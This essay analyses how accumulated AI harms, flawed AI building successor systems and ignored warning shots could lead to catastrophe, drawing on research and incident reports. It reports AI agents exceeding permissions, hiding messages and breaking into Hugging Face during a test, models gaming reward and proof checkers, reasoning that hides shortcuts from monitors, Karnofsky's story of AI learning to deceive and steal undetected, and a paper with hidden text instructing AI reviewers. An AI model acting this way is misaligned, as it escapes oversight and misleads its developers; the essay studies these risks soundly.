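In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak considers several single causes of disaster, including AI-assisted weapons and a loss of control over AI. If the transition to advanced AI goes badly, he guesses that the cause will be a "hot mess" of many problems combined, rather than any one of these alone. He compares this to World War I, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict.

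Most of the contributing harms are milder versions of the disasters he considers separately. Safety incidents could frighten people without causing mass casualties. Inequality could damage social cohesion without destroying democracy. Policy could swing between rushing AI into use and restricting it, leaving a country with autonomous weapons but no self-driving cars or medical AI. Countries with nuclear weapons might also fear that better defences will soon make their arsenals useless, which would give them a reason to strike first.

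Barak's sample scenario begins with the job losses, compute shortage and terrorist attack described earlier, after which the US government keeps new models from the public. Rumours spread about what the hidden models can do, and become more credible when one or two of the models act in the outside world without permission, much as OpenAI's research prototype did in the Hugging Face intrusion. China stops releasing open models and starts its own secret push towards superintelligence. As in the race to build the hydrogen bomb, each side acts out of fear of the other. Eventually one side believes that its AI and robots give it a large but temporary advantage, and is tempted to strike first.

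In this scenario, the early harms lead to war mainly by changing what governments fear and conceal. They need not make hospitals or power grids more fragile. The "hot mess" therefore differs from Kasirzadeh's collapse, even though both end in war. The scenario also requires much more than imperfect AI, because the final decision depends on a belief that advanced AI and robotics can win a war.

Barak's guess that a disaster would take this form is less informative than it sounds, because he describes the "hot mess" as a catch-all for combinations of the other scenarios and anything that fits none of them. Such a broad category could easily be more likely than any specific scenario, even if no particular combination is likely. He also thinks AI is more likely to turn out well than badly.

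### Whether the weakness or the trigger does the damage

Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that a modest disturbance could bring down a society that earlier harms have made fragile. The disturbance in MISTER is a large one, an attack that cuts off power on three continents. It might cause a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so the story doesn't show how much the earlier harms contributed. To find out, one would have to compare it with the same attack on a society without mass unemployment, propaganda and distrust.

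She could reply that the attack also resulted from accumulation, because attacks on the grid had been growing more sophisticated for years. That explains where the trigger came from, but she still needs separate support for the claim that society had lost the resilience to survive it.

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal offers a partial comparison. González del Pozo's *Social profiles and response patterns during the 2025 Iberian Peninsula power outage* reports that more than 50 million people lost power. Some of MISTER's next steps followed. The *Rapid Response Report* (2025) from CAAD, a coalition that tracks climate disinformation, reports that conspiracy theories and false claims that blamed renewable energy for the outage spread within hours.

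Widespread unrest did not follow the blackout in Spain. In a poll by CIS, the country's official survey centre, 88.2% of respondents rated the behaviour of their neighbours and the people they met as good or very good, and 3.8% rated it as bad or very bad (*88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout*). Of those who listened to the radio, 89.2% viewed the information they received positively.

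Spain's calm response to its blackout is evidence against the assumption that a large blackout plus disinformation leads to riots. It is weaker evidence against MISTER, because the outage was much shorter and smaller than the one in the story, and Spain had not been through 15 years of compounding harm. If anything, the calm response fits the view that the state of a society matters more than the size of the shock.

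Archaeologists have better evidence on that point. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, studied farming communities in what is now the southwestern United States. Between about AD 500 and 1300, they went through five upheavals in which building fell sharply and people often changed where they lived and how they built. Tree rings in the timber from their houses show how many trees they felled each year and what the climate was like.

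The researchers looked for a warning sign that mathematicians expect in systems close to a tipping point. As a system loses resilience, it recovers more slowly from disturbances, so one unusual year affects the next more strongly. Before four of the five upheavals, the link between one year's tree felling and the next year's grew stronger over several decades, and the fluctuations grew larger. The researchers estimated a probability of about 0.4% that such a series of increases would occur by chance.

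Drought alone does not explain the upheavals. Harvests were sometimes as bad or worse in earlier years without a collapse, and in one case building declined before the drought began. These cases come close to the comparison that MISTER lacks, because similar shocks had different effects at different times. The exception was the final upheaval, when farmers left the whole Four Corners region during a severe drought. Its warning signs were erratic, so the trigger may have mattered more. Tree felling is an indirect measure of social stability, and these were small farming societies.

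### Whether a collapse would last

The most serious objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh raises this objection herself and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected than any earlier civilisation. She points to Covid, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

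Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global. A global collapse would be harder to recover from than a local one, since no unaffected country would be left to help. But interconnection does not explain why survivors could not rebuild over the following centuries. Covid is evidence only that harm can spread worldwide, because trade, travel and schooling resumed within a few years.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that evidence of global disruption does not establish civilisational collapse, and that evidence of collapse does not establish extinction. Even a long collapse may not be permanent, since a society that remained poor and disorganised for centuries might still recover. Someone who claims that a collapse would be permanent needs to explain what would keep people from recovering. Two disasters that killed equally many people could lead to very different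 futures if only one left survivors with the knowledge and ability to cooperate that they needed to rebuild.

The MISTER scenario doesn't include a reason why survivors couldn't rebuild, though wars that destroyed knowledge or made large areas uninhabitable could be one. Bales gives somewhat better reasons to expect his outcomes to last. A regime can prevent people from organising against it, and competition can punish any country that takes decisions back from AI. Survivors of a simple collapse face no such obstacle. But Bales says only that the regime or the competition might last indefinitely, and he still has to show that it would.

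Early harms could also lead to permanent loss indirectly. Bales notes that a society with less capacity to respond would be more vulnerable to other disasters, such as pandemics and nuclear war. If one of these led to an existential catastrophe, AI would have contributed to it even though no AI system caused the final event.

### Whether one harm makes the next one worse

Earlier harms can also make a society stronger. After a bad month, the government in the earlier example might hire enough people to handle 150 incidents. It would then be better prepared for AI accidents than if the cyberattacks had never happened. INTERACTION depends on harms using up more capacity than they lead people to build.

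Prehistory provides some evidence that disturbances can make populations more resilient. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, used radiocarbon dates from 16 regions over 30,000 years to identify 154 downturns in which population fell below its expected path, with a median length of 98 years. Populations that had more frequent downturns suffered smaller losses in later ones and recovered better. The link was stronger for withstanding a downturn than for recovering from it.

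The findings weigh against a simple model in which every harm leaves a society weaker. But causation could partly run the other way, since a population that recovers quickly has time for more downturns. The study also measured only population size, so it can't show whether institutions recovered.

Its findings may be compatible with the Pueblo evidence. People can learn to cope with repeated droughts or raids if they have time between them. The Pueblo researchers suspected that pressures within communities, such as population growth and violence, had built up over decades. AI harms such as inequality and distrust look more like these internal pressures, while cyberattacks look more like the shocks that people learn to withstand. If so, a society could get better at stopping attacks while its politics kept getting worse.

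Evidence from modern disasters is thin. *A Rapid Assessment of Disaster Preparedness Needs and Resources* reports interviews with community organisations about hurricanes and Covid. One participant described disaster fatigue, saying people were tired of dealing with Covid and divided over masks, which made it hard to imagine the community coming together for a hurricane. However, 12 participants described how partnerships formed for earlier disasters helped with Covid, and 12 described benefits from disaster training. The set of interviews was small and did not measure which effect was larger. It supports the idea that one crisis prepares people for another at least as much as the idea that it wears them down.

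A loss of trust may last longer than fatigue. *Loss of Trust May Never Heal* found that almost three decades after a ferry disaster, its victims trusted the police and the courts less than the general Norwegian population did. The paper suggests that evasive authorities can permanently damage the trust of people who have to deal with them. Trust can also affect how people prepare for disasters. *How trust shapes individual resilience to natural hazards*, a review of earlier studies, found that trust in insurers and charities was associated with greater resilience, although the evidence was limited. For example, Americans who distrusted flood insurers were less likely to buy flood insurance.

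Together these studies make it plausible that the victims of a scheme like Robodebt would cope worse with a later disaster, though they don't test it. A disaster's victims are also a small part of the population, so a fall in their trust need not weaken a whole country.

### Evidence about AI in particular

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of an interaction between AI harms. It analyses a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI mainly replaced jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology than people who thought it created them, even after accounting for political views and social background.

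Such differences might have another cause, so the researchers also ran experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States. They presented AI to some participants as replacing jobs and to others as creating them. The first group reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and was less willing to get involved in decisions about AI's future.

This supports the claim that job losses from AI could weaken the institutions that would have to deal with other AI harms. Believing that AI will cause job losses may be enough to weaken them, even if the losses never happen. However, the experiments measured what people reported after a brief presentation, and the effect might not last or change how they vote. Part of the difference between groups may also come from a rise in trust among those who saw AI presented as a source of jobs.

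Other people who expect job losses may push for action. In a survey described in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents saw AI as harming the economy in several ways, for example by replacing skilled workers and cutting wages. These people tended to favour taxing and regulating AI, which might reduce its other harms. They also tended to favour limits on immigration, so some of their anger could be directed at people who had nothing to do with AI.

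The two studies are compatible, since someone can want AI regulation but feel that campaigning for it is pointless. Whether job losses weaken or strengthen a country's response may depend on whether a party or union organises these people.

An AI accident could also prevent some later harms and make others more likely, because it may lower people's opinion of other AI systems. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites research in which one AI's failure lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than one person's failure lowered their opinion of other people. It extends this research to moral judgments, and its subtitle gives the conclusion as "Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One". After a serious accident, people might therefore stop using other unreliable systems, which would prevent further harm. They might also reject AI systems that detect cyberattacks or diseases, which would leave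 them more exposed to both.

Each of these studies covers one step. There is no direct evidence for the whole sequence, in which one AI harm weakens a society and a second then does more damage as a result. There is also no evidence on whether the effects that reduce harm outweigh those that increase it.

### Benefits that the models leave out

Bales sets AI's benefits aside, and compares this to NASA studying how a space mission could fail without claiming that it will. He acknowledges that a full assessment would have to show that the benefits won't prevent the harms, and says only that he finds this plausible enough to explore.

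His approach is reasonable for deciding what to investigate, but it can't be used to judge how much to worry, because the benefits it omits could affect the capacity his argument depends on. He notes that AI could make governments more capable if they built it into their institutions. Tools that spread disinformation might also help to detect it.

Barak makes the strongest case for such benefits in cybersecurity, where MISTER's collapse begins. Companies have often neglected security because fixing flaws takes programmers' time away from new features. Cheap AI coding could remove that trade-off. Hospitals and town councils that can't afford security staff could use AI agents to install updates and watch their networks at all hours. He therefore expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run.

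Barak warns that attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders in the short run, and the flood of newly discovered software flaws in October 2026 suggests that this period has not ended. He is less sure about biological weapons, and has no clear sense of whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Harms could therefore accumulate in the years before defences catch up, which would be enough for the early part of either model to happen.

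Societies can also build resilience deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures such as screening synthetic DNA orders and planning responses to cyberattacks, but describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

### What later work adds, and whether anyone could see a collapse coming

Several later papers have adopted the accumulative hypothesis. Grey and Segerie divide systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones, and put mass unemployment, concentration of power and "enfeeblement" in the accumulative group. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies the hypothesis to jobs and education, arguing that falling shared prosperity, poorer learning and unequal access to AI could increase polarisation, and that their effects could cascade into a catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), on how people could slowly lose influence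 over society, cites Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as related work.

These papers show that the idea is useful for organising research, but they apply it without testing it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses a narrower definition, covering risks that develop through repeated conversations between people and AI. It presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that every system follows that path. Bales says that his model and Kasirzadeh's support each other because they use different framings and evidence. That support is limited, since both rely on the same largely untested claim that AI harms will weaken society's ability to respond.

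Another objection is that the accumulative hypothesis is too complex to predict anything. Kasirzadeh replies that its complexity is an advantage because the world is complex. She adds that researchers could monitor critical thresholds and early signs of instability, and she calls for computer simulations. But a realistic description can still be useless for prediction, and she doesn't say where the thresholds are. If a society survives many AI harms, a defender of the hypothesis can always say that not enough of them have accumulated yet.

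The Pueblo study shows how difficult monitoring would be. Scheffer and colleagues had a yearly record of eight centuries and knew when each period had ended, yet one of the five upheavals came without a clear warning. A government today would have perhaps a decade of data on AI harms and no way of knowing which measure to watch.

A narrower prediction, and one that is easier to test, is that if harms are accumulating, a society should take longer to recover from disturbances of similar size. Hospitals already record how long cyberattacks disrupt their services, and utilities record how long they take to restore power. Steadily longer recoveries after comparable incidents would support the hypothesis, provided that ageing equipment or budget cuts did not explain them. If recovery times steadily fell instead, that would suggest people were learning faster than the damage was building up.

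## What happens when flawed AI helps build its successors

Better AI could repair some of the damage that earlier systems do. Whether the next systems will be better depends partly on the current ones, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*, Google's engineers use Gemini 4 Argon every day to find bugs, move large bodies of code and design algorithms. People are still involved, and Google concluded in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that AI had automated some parts of AI research but had not significantly sped up the whole process.

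### How a flaw passes from one system to the next

Suppose the electricity companies in the hypothetical blackout build a second forecasting system and fill gaps in their records with the first system's old forecasts. The first system underestimated demand during rare cold spells, and the second learns the same mistake from what looks like ordinary data. The companies then check the second system's forecasts against the first's. The forecasts agree, and the engineers who might have noticed the problem left years ago.

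AI companies face the same risk with training data, because models learn partly from published text, which increasingly contains AI mistakes. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The rate rose most sharply in mid-2024, when AI writing tools were spreading.

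Developers can also have one model write example answers for the next to imitate, in a training stage called supervised fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties of the company's Gemini models seem to come from this stage and from earlier training on large amounts of text, which is a reason to worry about the examples. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, seems to matter less. The researchers don't extend the finding to other companies' models. Filtering the examples may not be enough, since Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

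An error in the training code can do as much damage as bad data. Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) describes a bug at OpenAI that reversed the sign of a model's reward. Human raters had given very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce the most explicit text it could, whatever the prompt. The team was asleep and noticed only after the training had finished. That mistake was obvious once somebody looked, but an AI system that makes thousands of changes to training code could introduce a subtler one that nobody notices.

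AI models also grade other models' work, and a grader that shares a model's blind spots will approve its mistakes. This is a real possibility, since models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. The work being graded can also influence the grader. Retraction Watch describes a published paper with tiny text, hidden in a graph, telling any AI reviewer to give the paper a good review. A model in training can learn to get undeserved good grades without hidden text, because it earns more reward for whatever its grader tends to favor.

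### The slop argument

Errors in safety research are especially dangerous, because that research is meant to catch the other errors. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that the typical route to catastrophe runs through such errors. Many other accounts focus on scheming, in which an AI system deliberately deceives its developers. In Wentworth's account, as Kendiukhov summarises it, the AI need not scheme at all. Developers ask an early, very capable system how to make much stronger systems safe. It produces slop, meaning work that looks sound but is not, in a field where checking is hard. The developers believe they have solved the problem and go on to build the stronger system. (Kendiukhov adds a route of his own, in which moderately superhuman AI wins because people respond so incompetently.)

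Abram Demski, another safety researcher, quotes the core of Wentworth's argument in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, an essay from early 2025. Nobody can check a method for controlling superintelligence by building a superintelligence and trying the method on it, because a failure could be fatal. The company's safety staff would have spent their time on weaker systems, so they would have little experience to judge by. By the time anyone realised the method didn't work, it would be too late.

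Better AI might not solve this. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 safety methods, of which 10 work, and reviewers approve nine of those 10. If they also approve 5% of the methods that don't work, they adopt four or five bad ones. If the bad methods look good enough that reviewers approve half, they adopt 45. Now suppose a newer system proposes 20 methods that work, but the other 80 are so convincing that reviewers approve 80% of them. If reviewers still approve 90% of the working methods, they adopt 18 good methods and 64 bad ones, so more bad methods get through even though the newer system proposes twice as many that work.

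Demski thinks AI output is already becoming convincing faster than it is becoming correct. When he asked models for new proofs, they gave plausible-looking arguments that assumed the conclusion in one of the steps, and the errors took longer to find with each new model. Those examples are out of date, because AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems since he wrote. But mathematics has unusually good ways of exposing bad arguments, so progress there is weaker evidence about fields that lack them.

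Demski also describes a programmer who tried a tool that builds a whole application from a short description. It seemed like magic, but a few hours later the programmer had lost most of his excitement and decided that the tool worked best on the simple examples people try first. Demski expects later tools to impress people for weeks, and eventually for months or years, before anyone finds their weaknesses.

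A commenter on the essay objected that if AI produces slop, its ideas for improving itself should be slop too, so it would never become a superintelligence. Demski replied that companies can quickly test whether a change to a model helps in the short term, and discard the changes that don't. Long-term effects are much harder to test. Companies therefore keep the changes that seem to work at first, including any that cause trouble later. This answers the objection if there are enough easily tested improvements to make AI much more powerful, which Demski thinks is likely but does not show.

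The commenter also suggested that the danger doesn't depend on slop. Developers can build a superintelligence by trial and error but can't make one safe that way, so they will probably learn to build one before they learn to make it safe. This would be true even if their AI assistants admitted that they had no answer. Demski replied that an honest "I don't know" is much better than a convincing mistake, because a company that hears it might wait. He accepts that the admission would make no difference to a company that intends to go ahead regardless.

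### How misbehaviour could disappear from view

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tells a story in which AI develops hidden goals. He wrote *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* on his blog Cold Takes to help readers picture the danger, and he thinks the details are very unlikely to match the future.

The story starts with customer service AI. It is too limited to have ambitions, but it gives false information about products, explains how to do illegal things and sometimes insults people. Companies penalise the bad answers in training and reward better ones. If they penalise too heavily, the AI also refuses to answer valid questions. Overall, the problems become much less frequent, and some people conclude that the market ensures safety because nobody will buy an unsafe product.

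In this scenario, a single AI system eventually becomes about as useful to a research team as a top human scientist. AI writes papers about AI almost by itself and designs better chips. It also helps with safety research, but that field gets less money and attention and advances more slowly. Companies start to give AI open-ended tasks, such as designing a car that outsells existing ones, and reward whatever looks like success to human judges. Some systems learn to fake success. They present new algorithms with invented data, and people use these algorithms for a while before discovering that they improve nothing. Other systems, which companies have told to make money, break into bank accounts.

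The companies respond as they did to the customer service problems. They penalise the behaviour and set up simulated situations in which the AI might misbehave, so they can penalise it there too. Incidents become rare again. But the companies still reward whatever looks good to the judges, which led to the deception, and the penalties mainly teach the AI to avoid getting caught. In Karnofsky's example, an AI that used to steal money at every opportunity now steals only when it expects to get away with it permanently, which requires it to plan much further ahead.

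Two people at an AI company then argue about whether to build a much larger model. One has a chart showing that incidents have plummeted and that the most powerful models have the fewest, and argues that a big enough model should have essentially none. The other replies that the models may simply be getting better at hiding what they do. Their colleagues recently spent a week examining an AI that had stolen money, but they could not explain why it did so. The company goes ahead because its competitors would. AI systems come to manage company finances, help write laws and direct drone fleets, and other AI systems build and train many of them. By the time anyone has diagnosed one incident, developers have improved on the AI behind it. Eventually AI holds essentially all the power.

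The two colleagues can't settle their argument with the chart they are both looking at, because a fall in detected deception can have several causes. Karnofsky writes that the AI may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when deception would be caught. He calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while concealing his doping. An AI that is honest whenever it might be caught could still be useful if audits are common enough. Karnofsky also accepts that his argument is far from conclusive and that ordinary training may work as intended.

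Google has reported a small real example of a penalty that hid a problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its answers. A shortcut here means earning a high score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's longer report:

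| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up by 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down by 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking quickly, when it was growing. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46.

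In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The result confirms an important step in Karnofsky's story, in which a penalty removes the evidence of a behaviour but not the behaviour itself. It doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything, since training could have made the penalised words rarer. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any product.

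Google says it avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, and urges other companies to keep that reasoning readable, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Avoiding such training removes the most direct way to repeat the mistake. Mowshowitz adds that this monitoring is getting harder anyway, and that Argon can often evade it when it has a reason to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.

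### Whether flaws grow or shrink

Barak doubts that current models scheme. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he calls their misalignment "bounded", meaning that a model's failures relate to the task it was given. The model may follow the letter of an instruction and miss its purpose, or pursue the task so eagerly that it breaks common-sense rules. It does not pretend to work on the task while pursuing an unrelated long-term goal. The Hugging Face intrusion fits this description because the agents were seeking the answers to the test they were taking. Barak accepts that scheming could emerge in more capable models.

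Even bounded misalignment could become very harmful once AI helps build AI. Barak treats the level of misalignment as changing continuously as each system improves on the last. He thinks it will either grow or shrink, because staying exactly the same would take an unlikely coincidence.

A simple model shows how much depends on the difference. Suppose that each flaw in one generation would lead to 1.5 flaws in the next if developers did nothing, because the old system's work goes into several parts of the new one. If developers find and remove a share of them:

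factor per generation = 1.5 × (1 − share removed)

Removing 20% of the flaws gives a factor of 1.2, and removing 47% gives a factor of about 0.8. The break-even point is one-third. If AI misbehaves on 1% of tasks at the start, the rate changes as follows:

| Generations | Factor of 0.8 | Factor of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 38% |

After one generation the rates are 0.8% and 1.2%, and a company could easily miss the difference if its tests are noisy or some of the misbehaviour is hidden. By the tenth generation the difference is large, but AI may be doing most of the testing by then.

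The rate could also level off without any coincidence. Suppose developers achieve a factor of 0.8, but each generation also introduces new flaws, unrelated to the old ones, that add 0.1 percentage points to the rate. The rate then falls towards 0.5% and stays there, because at that level inherited flaws contribute 0.4% and new ones 0.1%. So Barak's choice between growing and shrinking is too simple, though it is a useful guide to the early generations.

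Harm may not fall even if the rate does, because companies may trust each generation with riskier work, as the insurance firm did with its more accurate model.

Barak is optimistic that misalignment can be reduced as models become more capable, and he thinks this takes investment and good execution more than new discoveries. One hope is that a trustworthy model can check a successor only slightly more capable than itself, which can then check the next. In the scenario AI 2027, this chain fails when one model deliberately makes its successor worse. The outcome depends on how well each generation catches the flaws of the next, and nobody has measured this well.

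Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to calculate which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait, such as a tendency to deceive, more or less common. The method covers changes during training, not the whole path from one generation of AI to the next. But developers could use it to check whether a fix weakened the pressure behind a bad behaviour or only made the behaviour harder to see.

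### Where AI can catch its own errors

The best reply to the slop argument is that AI can find its own mistakes wherever there is a reliable way to check the answer. If misalignment is bounded, a model that checks another would have no reason to collude with it. Barak concludes that developers can then catch more failures by adding monitors, or by using a monitor stronger than the model it watches. If each monitor catches 60% of failures independently, three would catch about 94%, though the real gain would be smaller because monitors would miss some of the same failures.

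Mathematics should be the easiest place to test this reply. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

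OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that the other two relied on, and the company revised 14 more manuscripts. The three papers are a small example of how one flaw spreads to work that builds on it, and of how quickly people can find such a flaw in mathematics. OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, drawing on Scientific American, credits outside experts with the discovery that led to the withdrawals.

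The results without Lean proofs will take longer to check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or repairable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and a computer had checked only one, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

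The mathematician Melissa Lee, in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. When Lee asked ChatGPT about the collection of results, it called at least one of the high-profile ones "a serious hallucination". Either the model that wrote that result or the model that criticised it was wrong. A Lean proof can settle such a disagreement. Without one, people have to work through the paper, which takes them much longer than it takes AI to write a new one.

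Automatic checking also depends on a reliable checker. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which some of 100 AI agents found and exploited a flaw in the system that verified their proofs, although their instructions forbade cheating. Another 24% declined to use the flaw, and some of these reported the cheating. A company that acted on those reports could have repaired the checker.

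Safety research includes some questions that developers can check almost as well as a proof and others that they can't check at all:

| Safety question | Possible check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse known kinds of harmful request? | Send it thousands of them and count the refusals | Kinds of request that nobody thought of |
| Is a theorem about a monitoring method correct? | Verify the proof by computer | Whether real models satisfy the theorem's assumptions |
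| Does the model take shortcuts? | Score its work with tests it cannot see | Shortcuts that pass the hidden tests too |
| Can a tool detect a model's hidden goals? | Train a goal into a test model and see whether the tool finds it | Goals that arise in other ways and look different inside the model |
| Will the model behave well once it has power over people? | No realistic test is safe | Everything that changes when the test becomes real |

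Much of the everyday work of making AI safe involves questions whose answers can be checked. AI could speed up that work enormously, and its bad ideas would do little harm because they would fail the tests. Good tests could also catch most of the errors that pass from one generation of AI to the next through code, if companies took the time to write them.

The slop argument applies mainly to the questions near the bottom of the table. Karnofsky compares the last of them to the problem of King Lear, who had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters while he still held all of it. Their behaviour before he gave up the throne was a poor guide to their behaviour afterwards. Karnofsky also points out that the results of tests on weaker models may not hold for stronger ones, just as results in mice may not hold for people.

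Progress on questions that can be checked could make the others harder to judge. Suppose AI solves 95 of 100 safety problems, and computers confirm every solution. Its developers would have good reason to trust it, and they might extend that trust to its answers on the remaining five, which computers can't check. But the AI built its record only on problems where it could test and correct its ideas, so that record is weak evidence of how often it is right when it can't.

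## Whether early failures lead people to fix the problem

People will discover some of the flaws that tests miss only when a system does damage. If people survive the damage and learn from it, the failure may do more good than harm. Writers on AI risk call a harmful but survivable failure a "warning shot" if it could prompt people to act before a worse one. Imperfect AI should produce many warning shots, because it fails often and in public. Ngo's doubts about a slow-rolling catastrophe rested on a similar hope.

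### From a failure to a repair

A warning shot leads to a repair only if people notice the failure, trace it to its cause and make a lasting change. In the blackout example, a one-hour outage two winters earlier might have been enough to prompt a repair. Customers would have complained, the companies would have found that their system had learned from very few cold spells, and a regulator would have required each company to keep engineers who could check the forecasts.

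Suppose each of the three steps succeeds 70% of the time. One failure then leads to a lasting repair about 34% of the time. With five failures, the chance that at least one leads to a repair is much higher, if the outcomes are independent:

1 − (1 − 0.343)⁵ ≈ 0.88

Early failures may not be independent chances to fix the problem. If nobody has the authority to switch the system off, that last step will fail every time, so repeated failures won't make a fix more likely.

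OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes signals that the company missed before the intrusion. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent posting messages for other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which the company allowed. In early July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed an internal service, and the managers who handled the breakdown did not know that the agents were using it as a message board. The security team removed exposed passwords, blocked one known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then restarted its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board, and two days later one of them shared Hugging Face credentials that it had found exposed on the internet.

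The July repair treated the agents' behaviour as an ordinary security fault. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not during these tests. The company later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Finding the cause took longer than stopping the intrusion. The agents at first seemed to have broken in to steal the answers to their test, but most of them already had those answers. They believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, hoping to get past the check. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

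OpenAI found several deeper causes. Training had rewarded some elaborate forms of cheating. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The tests also lacked the safeguards that surround OpenAI's public products. When the company later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

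Depending on the cause, a company could build a more secure test environment, restore the missing safeguards, or change the training that rewarded cheating. The first is probably the easiest to announce, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. A company that investigates itself may settle for the cause that is easiest to fix. Three researchers from the nonprofit groups METR and Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises for six days. According to The Decoder, METR wants independently led investigations whenever AI agents cause a serious incident.

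A lasting change can also be the wrong one. In Karnofsky's story, for example, penalties teach an AI to avoid getting caught. Barak's "hot mess" also includes frightened governments that swing between rushing AI into use and restricting it. In its essay on the intrusion, the Foundation for American Innovation warns against reflexively banning whole categories of experiment, because a ban does not improve the response when an experiment escapes anyway.

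### What the Morris worm led to

The same essay contains the most developed example of a warning shot that worked. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He wanted to measure the size of the network, but the program spread far faster than he expected and overwhelmed the machines it infected. Within hours it had reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet.

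System administrators and researchers, most of whom had never met, took the Morris worm apart overnight and worked out a defence. They succeeded partly because some of them had one another's phone numbers. At a meeting five days later, representatives of government agencies and research laboratories agreed that someone needed to be in charge of responding to future incidents. This led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University.

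The official announcement of CERT came five weeks after the worm, though people later told the story as if it had appeared within 72 hours. The first team consisted of four part-time workers, some with no background in security. Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke, who studied the field's development from 1989 to 2005, found that the main difficulty was trust rather than technology. The informal network of acquaintances that had beaten the worm could not grow as fast as the internet. Experts spent about 15 years writing standards and a handbook for new teams, and people in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region built their own systems for accrediting teams. When the Melissa virus struck in 1999, much of the world still had no recognised response team.

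People noticed the failure, understood it within days and made a permanent change. But CERT, the institution they built, was better at responding to attacks than at preventing them, and WannaCry and NotPetya still spread widely almost three decades later. CERT is also a single example, chosen because it succeeded, so it shows that people can learn from a failure but is weak evidence of how often they do.

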